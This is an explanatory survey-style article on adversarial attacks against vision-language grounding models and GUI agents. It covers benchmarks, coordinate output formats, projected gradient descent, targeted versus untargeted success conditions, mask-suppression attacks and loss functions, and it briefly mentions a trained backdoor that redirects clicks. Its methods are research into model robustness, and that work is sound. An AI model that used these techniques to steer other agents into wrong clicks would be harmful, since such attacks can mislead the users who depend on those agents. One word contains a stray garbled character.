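# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on vision-language grounding models

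## How a grounding model reports a location and how an image can be perturbed

A vision-language grounding model is a neural network that takes an image and a phrase and returns the location in the image that the phrase refers to. A household robot can use one to find "the book on the table", and a software agent that operates a computer can use one to find the right button. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model return a different location. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong location, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns the location the attacker chose.

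### Photographs and screenshots

Most research on grounding uses one of two tasks. In referring expression comprehension, the image is a photograph, and the model returns a box around the object that a phrase describes. The usual benchmarks are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, whose photographs all come from Microsoft's COCO collection. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016) compares the three on a picture of several giraffes. For the same animal, RefCOCO has the phrase "giraffe on left", RefCOCO+ has "giraffe with lowered head", and RefCOCOg has "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn".

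The phrases in RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg differ because people produced them under different rules. The first two datasets come from a two-player game in which one player describes a marked object and the other, who sees only the picture and the phrase, has to click on it. RefCOCO+ players could not use location words, so their phrases rely on appearance. Each of these two datasets has about 142,000 phrases for some 50,000 objects, averaging about three and a half words per phrase. RefCOCOg, introduced in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2015), uses phrases that paid workers wrote outside a game, and these average more than eight words. Pictures in all three datasets tend to contain several objects of the same kind, so a model that only recognises a giraffe will often pick the wrong one. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ also split their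 test pictures into those with several people (test A) and those with several objects of some other kind (test B), and attack papers report results on the two separately.

The other task is graphical user interface (GUI) grounding, in which the model receives a screenshot and an instruction and returns the place to click. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a phone screen with the instruction "View the new album of Jony J". The correct answer is "click (0.49, 0.40)", a point just left of the middle and 40% of the way down. The paper's benchmark, ScreenSpot, covers phones, desktop programs and websites. Annotators took the screenshots, drew a box around each element of interest and wrote an instruction for it. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) later found misspelt instructions, questions with more than one valid answer and misplaced boxes, and changed 144 of the 1,272 questions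 to produce ScreenSpot-v2.

Elements on a screen are small. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) drew one element at random from each of 896 ScreenSpot-v2 tasks, and the median element covered 0.8% of the screen. Models have still become good at finding them. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models score 93 to 96% on ScreenSpot-v2. The models that researchers have attacked are a little older. OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, which Ran and Zhao tested, answer about 84% and 88% of the questions correctly on unperturbed images.

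### From digits to a click

Many grounding models are language models with an image encoder, and they give a location as ordinary text. OS-Atlas답 outputs a box as four numbers (left, top, right, bottom), and UGround outputs a point as two. The scale varies by model. SeeClick's model uses fractions between 0 and 1 with two decimals, and *MiniGPT-Med* (2024), a radiology model, uses 0 to 100. OS-Atlas and UGround use 0 to 1000, where 1000 stands for the full width or height of the image. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) adopts the same scale for a widely used family of general models, on the grounds that it copes better with images of different sizes and shapes.

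Suppose a point model places a button at a horizontal position of 512. It generates the token "5", then "1" given "5", then "2" given "51". A parser, which is ordinary code outside the model, reads the three characters as 5 × 100 + 1 × 10 + 2 × 1. The position is in thousandths of the screen's width, so on a screen 1,920 pixels wide the click lands at pixel 983. Changing the first digit to 6 would move the click 192 pixels to the right, while changing the last digit by one would move it about two pixels, even though each change replaces a single token.

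If the model outputs a box, the click goes to the box's centre. For example, the box 480, 300, 544, 340 gives a click at ((480 + 544) / 2, (300 + 340) / 2), or (512, 320). *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark of professional software, uses the same rule. Averaging halves the effect of an error in a single edge, so a left edge that is off by 100 units shifts the click by 50. If the parser cannot read the answer, there is no click.

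Some models report locations without digits. *Kosmos-2* (2023) divides the image into a grid and gives each cell its own token in the vocabulary, so two tokens describe a box, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. Because these tokens have no hundreds or ones digits, reasoning about place value doesn't apply to them.

Other systems return a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. In *GenSeg-R1* (2026), the language model still writes text, giving a box and two points inside the object, and a separate segmentation model, SAM 2, turns these into the mask. An error in the box can therefore spoil the mask even when SAM 2 works correctly.

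The last format is a label from a list of candidates. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) overlays marks on the regions of an image before the model receives it, and the model names a mark instead of giving coordinates. Many earlier systems for referring expressions also received a set of candidate boxes and picked the one that best matched the phrase. Such a model may choose the wrong candidate, but it can only point to places that the candidates cover.

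### When an answer counts as correct

For photographs the standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, G) = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Here P is the predicted box and G is the ground-truth box, which the annotators drew. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A prediction counts as correct when its IoU exceeds 0.5, and IoU@0.5 is the share of predictions that are correct. *Learning Structured Visual Compositional Representations for Weakly Supervised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) still uses this measure on all three photograph benchmarks.

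A predicted box of exactly the right size fails the threshold if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, or diagonally by about 18% of its width and height. Good models still pass most of the time. In *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that the general-purpose model MiniGPT-v2, before any attack, passed between 70.30% (RefCOCO+, test B) and 89.39% (RefCOCO, test A) of the time.

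Scores from the candidate-list format depend on where the candidate boxes come from. *Improving Referring Expression Grounding with Cross-modal Attention-guided Erasing* (2019) distinguishes a setting that uses the annotators' boxes from one that uses boxes proposed by an object detector. The strongest model in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* scored 76.59% on RefCOCO's test B with annotated boxes and 55.16% with detected ones.

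For screenshots, a prediction is correct if the click falls inside the ground-truth box. Ran and Zhao count a click on the border as inside.

When a model outputs boxes, the click test is more lenient than the IoU test. If a predicted box has an IoU above 0.5, its centre must lie inside the ground-truth box, because a centre outside would leave at least half of the predicted box without overlap. But a well-centred box with four times the area of the ground truth gives a correct click and an IoU of 0.25. An attack that only changes the size of a box can therefore greatly reduce the IoU without moving the click.

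Both tests also assume that the parser reads the numbers on the same scale the model used. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) checks this assumption on medical scans, where none of the 9,630 test questions specifies a scale. The paper scores the same answers from Qwen3.5 models both as pixels and as thousandths of the image. The best mean IoU under either reading was 13.30%, against 72.55% for a specialised model, so a mix-up of scales did not explain the failure in this case. The check is easy to run, and without it a low score could mean either that the model cannot locate objects or that the parser is set to the wrong scale.

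The click test can reject a click that does the right thing, because interfaces often offer several ways to do the same thing. A product's picture and its title may both open the same page, yet the benchmark has a box around only one of them. Yuan and colleagues executed the clicks of three strong models on a code-hosting site and an online shop. Among the clicks that the box test rejected, about one in five on the code-hosting site and one in three on the shop had the intended effect. In their audit of rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2, the share was 6.4% overall and 14.4% on web pages. These clicks were all on clean images, and clicks displaced by an attack may hit such duplicates less often.

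### The probability of an answer

Before choosing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, and since products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, researchers take logarithms and add. For an image I, an instruction q and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the sequence log-likelihood is

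$$\log p(y \mid I, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I, q)$$

If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.6, "1" a probability of 0.5 after "5", and "2" a probability of 0.4 after "51", the string "512" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Its log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of those three probabilities, about −2.1. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which is this sum with its sign reversed, often averaged over the tokens.

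In normal use, the model isn't given the answer and has to generate it, often by greedy decoding, in which it repeatedly picks the most probable token and appends it to the text. This makes it hard to calculate how a small change to a pixel would affect the answer, because the chosen token switches abruptly from one option to another, which gives no useful gradient.

Teacher forcing avoids this problem. The attacker feeds the model a fixed reference answer, such as "512", and reads the probability of each of its tokens given the reference tokens before it. Because the model doesn't have to pick any tokens, these probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels and have gradients.

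Teacher forcing creates a gap between what the attacker optimises and what the model later generates on its own. Under teacher forcing, the model always scores the "1" after the reference "5". In free generation it may write a "4" first, and then the high probability of "1" after "5" is irrelevant. Ran and Zhao therefore use teacher forcing only to compute the perturbation, and judge success from a separate run with greedy decoding and no reference answer.

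### Bounded changes to the image

An attacker who could repaint the image could obviously make a model return anything. The usual rule therefore limits how much each pixel value may change. Write the change as δ, an array of the same size as the image. Its l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the rule is that this norm must not exceed a budget ε:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

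Attacks on grounding models commonly let each pixel value change by up to 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. Some papers write this budget as 16 and others as 16/255, depending on whether they store pixels as whole numbers or as fractions. The budget applies to each value separately, so an attacker may alter all of the roughly 2.8 million red, green and blue values in a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels.

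The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Earlier work on image classifiers had used a single step along the sign of the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for taking many small steps and returning to the permitted range after each one. For a loss L and a step size α, one step is

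$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon]}\big(\delta \pm \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then clips any change that exceeds the budget. With the plus sign, the step raises the loss, which makes an answer less probable if the loss is that answer's cross-entropy. The minus sign does the opposite. Both versions are called "descent".

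With a budget of 16, a pixel value of 200 stays between 184 and 216 however many steps the attacker takes. A value of 250 can go down to 234 but only up to 255, the maximum in a valid image. Gao and colleagues use 100 steps of size 1, as do Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, and Ran and Zhao. This is enough for a value to cross its permitted range three times.

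It is less certain that this is enough to find the best attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. But their networks classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and the result may not carry over to a language model with seven billion parameters. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that even for classifiers, an accurate estimate of robustness may take thousands of steps. A failed attack with 100 steps is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the weakness, though a successful one proves that the weakness exists.

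PGD requires gradients, which an attacker can compute only with access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute the gradient of any loss with respect to the image. Gao and colleagues assume white-box access, as do Ran and Zhao. Zhao and colleagues assume it for their targeted attack, but their untargeted attack uses only the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers for the language model. This weaker requirement is realistic when a developer has built on a public encoder.

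An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can query the model many times and infer from the outputs which changes help, or compute the perturbation on a different model, to which they have full access, and hope that it transfers. Transferred attacks are usually weaker. A classifier of tiny photographs that Mądry and colleagues hardened kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against attacks transferred from other networks.

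## Displacing a prediction versus choosing where it lands

In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an image classifier assigns the label C(x) to an image x whose correct label is y. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives the altered image any label except y, and a targeted attack succeeds when it gives the image a particular wrong label, y*, that the attacker chose in advance.

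Success is harder to define for locations than for labels, because two labels are either the same or different, while two locations can partly overlap or be any distance apart. Before counting successes, researchers have to decide how far a prediction must move to be wrong and how close it must come to the chosen location to be on target.

### Two sets of outputs

Let R be the set of outputs that are right for an image I and a phrase q, and let T be the set of outputs that the attacker wants. If f(I + δ, q) is the model's output on the perturbed image, the two conditions are

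$$\text{untargeted: } f(I+\delta, q) \notin R \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f(I+\delta, q) \in T$$

with δ inside the perturbation budget in both cases.

For clicks, R and T are regions of the screen. Ran and Zhao use the ground-truth region and a target region, and test the click r that results from parsing the answer:

$$\text{untargeted: } r \notin B_{\mathrm{gt}} \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } r \in B_{\mathrm{tgt}}$$

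For boxes, R and T are collections of boxes. Gao and colleagues apply the usual 0.5 threshold to both the ground truth and the target, so for a predicted box P the conditions are

$$\text{untargeted: } \mathrm{IoU}(P, B_{\mathrm{gt}}) \le 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \mathrm{IoU}(P, B_{\mathrm{tgt}}) > 0.5$$

A box can therefore be wrong while lying entirely on the right object, if it covers half of the ground-truth box or less.

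Other models with continuous outputs raise the same question of thresholds. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that attacks on such models have no formal definition. It uses no threshold and defines the adversarial example as the permitted change that moves the output furthest. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to move by at least a fixed amount. Grounding papers take their threshold from the benchmark's annotations, so it varies by element. A click at the centre of a 20-pixel-wide icon must move more than 10 pixels sideways to miss, while a click at the centre of a 600-pixel-wide search bar must move more than 300.

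In a targeted attack, the size of the target region determines how precisely the attack must place the prediction. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) uses the term "semi-targeted" for attacks that only need to keep the output between a lower and an upper bound. By that definition, all targeted click attacks are semi-targeted, because any click between the region's left and right edges and between its top and bottom edges succeeds.

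An attack's measured success also depends on what the attacked output is compared with. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: the model's original output, the correct answer for the original input, and the correct answer for the altered input. Attack papers on grounding use the annotation of the original image. This is reliable for a faint perturbation, which leaves every button where it was, but less so for a decoy, a visible element that the attacker adds to a screenshot, because a second, similar button could make the instruction ambiguous. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, pasted icons into screenshots and discarded any that looked too much like the true element or overlapped its box too much.

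### Every hit is a miss, but few misses are hits

If R and T have no output in common, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because any output in T is outside R. An untargeted success isn't always a targeted one, because an output outside R may also be outside T. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues pasted random icons at random places on the screen. This made GUI-Owl-7B, a model trained to operate interfaces, miss the right element in up to 23% of cases, but almost none of its clicks landed on a pasted icon. The missed clicks landed on other elements that were already on the screen.

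For boxes, the requirement that no output be both correct and on target is stricter than it looks. If two equal boxes, one around the true object and one around the target, sit side by side and overlap even slightly, a prediction that exactly encloses both has an IoU above 0.5 with each, so it counts as both correct and on target. This cannot happen if the two boxes do not overlap, because an IoU above 0.5 means that the shared area is more than half of the predicted box, and two separate areas cannot each contain more than half of it.

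Ran and Zhao meet the requirement by choosing only targets that have zero IoU with the ground-truth region. The only exception is trivial, since a click is inside both regions if it lands exactly on an edge they share.

Gao and colleagues state no such rule for their permuted attack, which targets the box of another object in the same photograph. On unperturbed images, the model's answers already met the target condition in 8.89% of cases, compared with 0.13% when the target was a fixed corner. Some of these accidental hits may come from overlapping boxes, and others from the model picking the wrong person in a crowd. The paper does not separate the two, so 8.89% is best treated as the baseline that a permuted attack has to beat.

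### What an attacker can aim at

The simplest target is the same fixed location for every phrase. Gao and colleagues call this an exclusive attack, and use a box in the top left corner that covers 4% of the photograph. Zhao and colleagues use the same corner, but their region covers only 0.04% of the screenshot. If it has the same proportions as the screen, it measures about 38 by 22 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 display. There may be nothing to click in the corner, in which case a hit shows that the attacker can control the location but doesn't make the agent do anything in particular.

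In a permuted attack, the target depends on the phrase. The attack aims to make the model return the box of the next object on the list for each object's phrase, and the first object's box for the last object's phrase. With three men in a row, the model would return the man in the middle for "man on left", the man on the right for "man in the middle", and the man on the left for "man on right". The attack needs at least two objects.

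Ran and Zhao draw the target at random from the other annotated elements on the same screen, so a successful attack lands on something a user could have clicked. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls random selection the average case. In its best case, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports the easiest to hit, and in its worst case the hardest. On a screen, an attacker who would accept any of several buttons is closer to the best case. An attacker who needs a payment to go through has to hit one particular button, and the average over random elements may be a poor guide to how hard that is.

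An attacker can also name the target in words. *IAG* (2025) does this with a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In its examples, the model returns the "wishlist icon" when a user asks for "Back", and "send" when the user asks for "X". In photographs, a request for "the black shoe" returns "the white shoe". Unlike coordinates, a name can in principle work on a screen whose layout the attacker has never seen.

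The last kind of target is the location of something the attacker has added, such as a decoy or a visible trigger, so T moves with the added object. For each attempt, Yang and colleagues record whether the click missed the true element (L1, the untargeted condition) and whether it landed on a pasted icon (L2, the targeted condition), so a single experiment measures both.

### One phrase or every phrase

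An attacker who tampers with an image often cannot know what the user will ask about it. This makes the order of events important. Write T_q for the set of outputs the attacker wants when the phrase is q. An attack may need a new perturbation for every phrase, or a single perturbation may work for all of them:

$$\forall q\ \exists \delta:\ f(I+\delta, q) \in T_q \qquad\qquad \exists \delta\ \forall q:\ f(I+\delta, q) \in T_q$$

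The condition on the right is much stronger. It implies the condition on the left, but satisfying the left one does not guarantee the right one, because the perturbations for two phrases may be incompatible.

Gao and colleagues describe the exclusive attack as sending all objects to the same box regardless of the phrase, but the objective they optimise contains only one phrase at a time. The same is true of their permuted attack, so their formula doesn't require one perturbation to send each phrase to a different place, which rotating all the boxes in a picture at once would need. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), on vision-language models in general, explicitly states the stronger requirement that the same perturbed image should produce the attacker's chosen response to many different questions. But its basic formal objective also contains a single question, and success on other questions has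 to be tested separately.

### Cases at the edge of the definitions

A limit on IoU does little to prevent overlap when two boxes differ in size. If a decoy 100 pixels square completely covers a button 20 pixels square, their IoU is only 0.04, yet any click on the button also lands on the decoy. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by prompting the model that places their icons to use adjacent, non-overlapping positions. Limiting the share of the true element that the decoy can cover would prevent overlap more directly.

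An answer that the parser cannot read produces no click, so it is in neither region. Ran and Zhao follow the definitions and count it as an untargeted success and a targeted failure. For the user, though, an agent that stalls is a different problem from one that presses the wrong button.

An untargeted attack fully succeeds if the click lands one pixel outside the ground-truth region, and a targeted attack fully fails if the click lands one pixel outside the target region. The wind power paper avoids such cutoffs by measuring how far the prediction is from what the attacker wanted. For grounding, the cutoffs seem to matter little in practice. When Ran and Zhao's strongest targeted attack failed, the median click landed about 0.49 from the centre of the target on both models, with screen width and height each scaled to 1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the median click at the first successful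 attack was at least 210 pixels from the centre of the true element for each of the five models whose distances they report.

Several elements on a page can do the same thing, such as a product's picture and its title, but the benchmark's R contains only the annotated one. If that is the picture, moving the click to the title counts as an untargeted success, even though the agent still does what the user asked. It also counts as a targeted success if the title happens to be the randomly drawn target. Requiring zero overlap doesn't help, because the picture and the title are in different places. Executing the click and checking the result, as Yuan and colleagues did on clean images, would solve this.

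### When the output vanishes

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MBA*, attacked three models that segment whatever a phrase describes. They wanted an image for which the model returns an empty mask, with no pixels marked, whatever the user types. They suggest that the attack, besides exposing a weakness, could protect people who don't want models to pick out sensitive content in their personal photographs.

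The experiment used 750 images from each of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. For every object in an image, one phrase was used to compute the perturbation and the remaining phrases, about four times as many, were kept for testing. The perturbation, limited to 16/255, pushes the predicted mask towards an empty one for all the chosen phrases at once. Typically every ten steps, the method also changes the phrases' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) to make the object reappear, so the image perturbation has to overcome phrases that are harder to suppress than the originals. The attacker discards the changed embeddings at the end, and the test uses the held-out phrases unaltered.

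An attack counts as successful if the predicted mask has fewer than 30% as many pixels as the true mask. The table gives the success rates on RefCOCO, followed by the mean IoU between the predicted and true masks.

| Model | Optimised on one phrase | One phrase per object | One phrase per object, with changed embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVF-SAM | 36.61%, IoU 40.17% | 81.72%, IoU 10.79% | 84.06%, IoU 9.85% |
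| EVF-SAM2 | 15.97%, IoU 60.45% | 26.39%, IoU 47.29% | 34.55%, IoU 40.92% |
| DMMI | 43.07%, IoU 23.89% | 65.97%, IoU 11.65% | 71.02%, IoU 10.24% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more phrases, and changing the embeddings adds another two to eight percentage points. The jump from the first column to the second probably overstates the problem of unfamiliar wording, because an image optimised on one phrase was optimised for one object, while the test phrases also covered the other objects in the picture. EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2 build on Segment Anything (SAM), which takes clicks as prompts. Perturbations computed against clicks, without any text, succeeded in less than 6% of cases when the user typed a phrase instead.

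The success rate depends only on the number of pixels in the mask, so a small mask on the wrong object counts as a success and a full-sized one as a failure, even though the model has mislocated the object in both cases. The IoU column partly makes up for this. On EVF-SAM, the full method left little of the true mask, so the suppression was real. On EVF-SAM2, an average IoU of about 41% remained, and the attack failed about two-thirds of the time.

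Chen and colleagues call their attack targeted because they specify the output in advance, with T containing only the empty mask. Papers on object detection, where a model draws boxes around everything it recognises, disagree about this label. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists "object-vanishing", which makes all detections disappear, as one of three targeted attacks. *DETOUR* (2026) calls the same outcome an untargeted disappearance attack. *ODPure* (2026) uses disappearance to mean the loss of one chosen object, and lists it alongside mislabelling an object and generating a false one in a specified region. The confusion arises because "targeted" can mean either that the attacker specifies the output or that the attacker singles out an object, and making everything vanish is targeted only in the first sense.

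For grounding, suppression is best treated as a third goal. If the object is in the image, an empty mask is always wrong, so suppression counts as untargeted success. But an empty mask has no location, so it can't meet a condition about where the prediction lands. Chen and colleagues show that one image can make a model return the same empty mask for many phrases. This doesn't establish that one image could also send those phrases to a chosen place, which would require the perturbation to remove the mask from one object and create one on another. *Attack-SAM* (2023) also treats these as separate tasks, first removing a mask and then enlarging one or generating any mask the attacker wants. In its enlargement examples, the mask could grow to fill the whole image, so an attack can add pixels to a mask, at least when the prompt is a click.

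### Is a smaller target harder to hit?

Steering a prediction to a chosen target seems clearly harder than displacing it. The median target in Ran and Zhao's tasks covers 0.8% of the screen, whereas an untargeted attack can move the prediction almost anywhere on it. Researchers who study classifiers often treat the matter as settled. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* calls untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful", and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls generating targeted examples "a strictly harder problem".

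For a fixed image, phrase and budget, and a target T that shares no output with R, any perturbation that steers the prediction into T also displaces it from R. An attacker who always found the best perturbation would therefore displace the prediction at least as often as they steered it, and would never need a larger budget to do so. *Obfuscated Gradients* points out that the order of difficulty is reversed for a defender. A model that no permitted perturbation can push out of R is also safe from every such target, but a model that resists one target may still be pushed to other outputs outside R.

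The logic does not establish how large the gap is. A target area of 0.8% of the screen implies a much lower success rate only if an attack can reach all parts of the screen about equally well. Grounding models are trained to point at elements, so a small button may be easier to reach than a large stretch of empty background. Ran and Zhao's results give some reason to doubt that success depends mainly on area. They divided their targets into four groups by size, with every target in the largest group at least six times the area of any in the smallest. Their strongest attack hit 46.8% of the smallest targets and 46.2% of the largest on OS-Atlas, and 59.6% and 66.8% on UGround. Distance from the true element mattered more. For the furthest quarter of targets, success fell to 32.0% on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround, against 44.9% and 62.7% overall.

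The argument also depends on the attacker's algorithm being equally good at both tasks, which is often false for classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but that aiming at each wrong class in turn can work better in practice. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested this on defended classifiers with two attack methods. Each method had an untargeted version with five random restarts and a targeted version aimed at the nine most plausible wrong classes, and any wrong label counted as a success. The targeted version reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 comparisons for one method and 29 of 32 for the other. Whether this carries over to grounding is an open question, though an attacker could certainly aim at several elements in turn and keep whichever attempt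 worked.

Comparing the success rates of targeted and untargeted attacks is informative only if both attacks have the same access to the model and the same cases count for each. Under equal conditions, an ideal untargeted attack would succeed at least as often as an ideal targeted one. Zhao and colleagues report a higher targeted than untargeted rate for SeeClick, but their targeted attack used the whole model, their untargeted attack used only its vision encoder, and they calculated the two rates differently.

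## Loss functions for displacing the prediction

PGD needs a loss that changes smoothly with the pixels. An untargeted attack's success condition doesn't provide one, because a click is either inside the ground-truth region or outside it. The attacker therefore maximises a substitute that tends to increase as the prediction goes wrong. Researchers have used three substitutes against grounding models, and each can increase a lot while the click stays on the right element.

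### Changing the image embeddings

The vision encoder splits an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its embedding. Write E(I) for all the embeddings of image I. Gao and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, maximise the squared distance between the embeddings of the original image and those of the perturbed one:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \|E(I+\delta) - E(I)\|_2^2$$

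The formula contains no phrase, no correct answer and no part of the language model, so an attacker needs only the encoder's weights. The attacker computes one perturbation for all the phrases a user might type, though it may not succeed for every phrase. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this partial access "gray-box". Leaving out the language model also saves computation. The paper's encoder-only attack took about an eighth as long as an earlier attack on the full model.

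This objective was in use before it was applied to grounding. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) averaged the same squared distance over three public encoders and tested the resulting images on Google's Bard chatbot, whose weights were not public. Bard described some of the images incorrectly and refused to answer questions about others.

Many encoders produce a class token, which summarises the whole image, as well as patch embeddings, so an attacker has to choose which to change. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) attacks the class token for classification and the patch embeddings for segmentation and depth estimation, where the output varies across the image. For models that generate text from images, Mei and colleagues argue for attacking the patch embeddings, because the language model typically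 uses those. Under their assumptions, an attack on the class token changes the patch embeddings by at most about 3/√n times as much as a direct attack of the same strength, where n is the number of patches. The encoder they tested has 256 patches, so this limit is less than a fifth.

There is also a difficulty in getting started. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the embeddings with respect to the pixels, the gradient of the objective is

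$$2\,J^{\top}\big(E(I+\delta) - E(I)\big)$$

When δ is zero, the bracket and the gradient are both zero, so PGD would never take its first step. For this reason, *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which attacks robot models by changing their weights instead of their images, rejects a squared deviation from the clean output. Ran and Zhao avoid the problem by starting from a random perturbation within the budget.

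The main weakness of the embedding objective is that it ignores where the target element is. Squared distance adds up the changes in all patches, and if the image has 256 patches, an element that covers 0.8% of the screen fills about two of them. A change in the embeddings of an empty toolbar counts as much as an equal change at the target button. The toolbar change may still affect the prediction, since the model combines information from different patches, but the loss doesn't measure that effect.

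Mei and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for models in which a single linear layer connects the encoder to the language model. The size of the change in the language model's input is at least the size of the change in the patch embeddings multiplied by the layer's smallest singular value, which is the smallest factor by which the layer scales any vector. If that value is above zero, the layer cannot completely cancel the perturbation. But the guarantee covers only the language model's input, and a changed input can still produce the same click.

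They also worry that maximising squared distance may mostly change dimensions that the connecting layer barely responds to, so they minimise the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings instead. Cosine similarity depends only on direction. Changing an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1, whereas changing it to (4, 3) gives a squared distance of only 2 but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.96. The two losses can therefore lead to different perturbations, but neither includes a location.

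For all that, embedding distance displaced more boxes than the likelihood objective in Gao and colleagues' experiments on photographs.

### Making the correct answer improbable

Gao and colleagues call their other untargeted method the textual bounding box attack. It makes the text of the correct location as improbable as possible. If y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the correct answer, the objective is

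$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I+\delta, q)$$

The attacker maximises the cross-entropy of the correct answer, using teacher forcing to compute it. This requires the user's phrase, the annotated location and the weights of the whole model. The resulting perturbation is specific to one phrase unless the attacker adds up the losses for several phrases.

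Suppose a button spans 480 to 544 horizontally, in thousandths of the screen's width, with its centre at 512. For a model that outputs points, Ran and Zhao use the centre as the reference answer. The objective makes "512" less probable, but any value from 480 to 544 is a correct horizontal position. Changing the answer from 512 to 519 moves the click 7 units and leaves it on the button, while changing it to 912 moves the click 400 units, so it misses. Each change replaces one digit, and the loss is the same if the correct digit has the same probability in both cases.

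The loss also doesn't depend on which wrong digit replaces the right one. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, describe this as a general fault of training language models on numbers. Cross-entropy treats the ten digits as unordered labels, so when the right digit is 2, predicting a 3 is no better than predicting a 9. When they added a loss that depends on numerical distance and retrained a language model on mathematics questions, its accuracy on question types seen in training rose from 64% to as much as 75%.

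Another problem for an attacker is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. Reducing the probability of the final "2" in "512" to one in a million raises the loss by about 13.8 but moves the click by at most 7 units. Reducing the probability of each of the three digits to 2% raises the loss by only about 11.7, even though it is much more likely to move the click off the button.

The gradient can also make the attack begin with the digit that has the least effect on the click. As the logit of the correct digit falls, the loss rises at a rate of 1 − p, where p is that digit's probability and a logit is the raw score from which the model computes the probability. Suppose the model gives the hundreds digit a probability of 0.99 and the ones digit 0.4. The rates are then 0.01 and 0.6, so the ones digit has 60 times the influence on the gradient if both logits respond equally to the pixels.

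The loss may include tokens other than digits. OS-Atlas repeats the instruction before it gives the box, and Ran and Zhao's version of this objective covers every token of that answer, including the repeated instruction and the punctuation. They also tested a version restricted to the coordinate digits. Another possible repair is to give the hundreds digit more weight, but the loss would still treat a change from 5 to 6 the same as a change from 5 to 9.

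### Why the parsed coordinate has no useful gradient

The obvious remedy is to directly maximise the distance between the predicted click and the true one. Greedy decoding makes this difficult because its output switches abruptly from one token to another. The parser poses no such difficulty, since it only multiplies and adds.

Suppose that the hundreds digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3, and that a perturbation gradually shifts probability from 5 to 9. The coordinate is still 512 when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, then jumps to 912 just past the halfway point. Before and after the jump, a tiny change to the pixels does not change the coordinate, so the derivative is zero. At the jump, the derivative does not exist. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) states more generally that selecting a maximum is a function that is flat almost everywhere,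 so gradients cannot pass back through it.

Later digits add a second break in the gradient path. The model receives each selected digit as input before it generates the next one, so the tens digit depends on the pixels partly through the selection of an earlier digit, which has no useful derivative.

*Jag* (2026) adds a regression head to a small Qwen model. This layer outputs the box's centre, width and height as four continuous numbers instead of selecting tokens, so an attacker with access to the weights could directly differentiate a loss based on the box's distance from another box.

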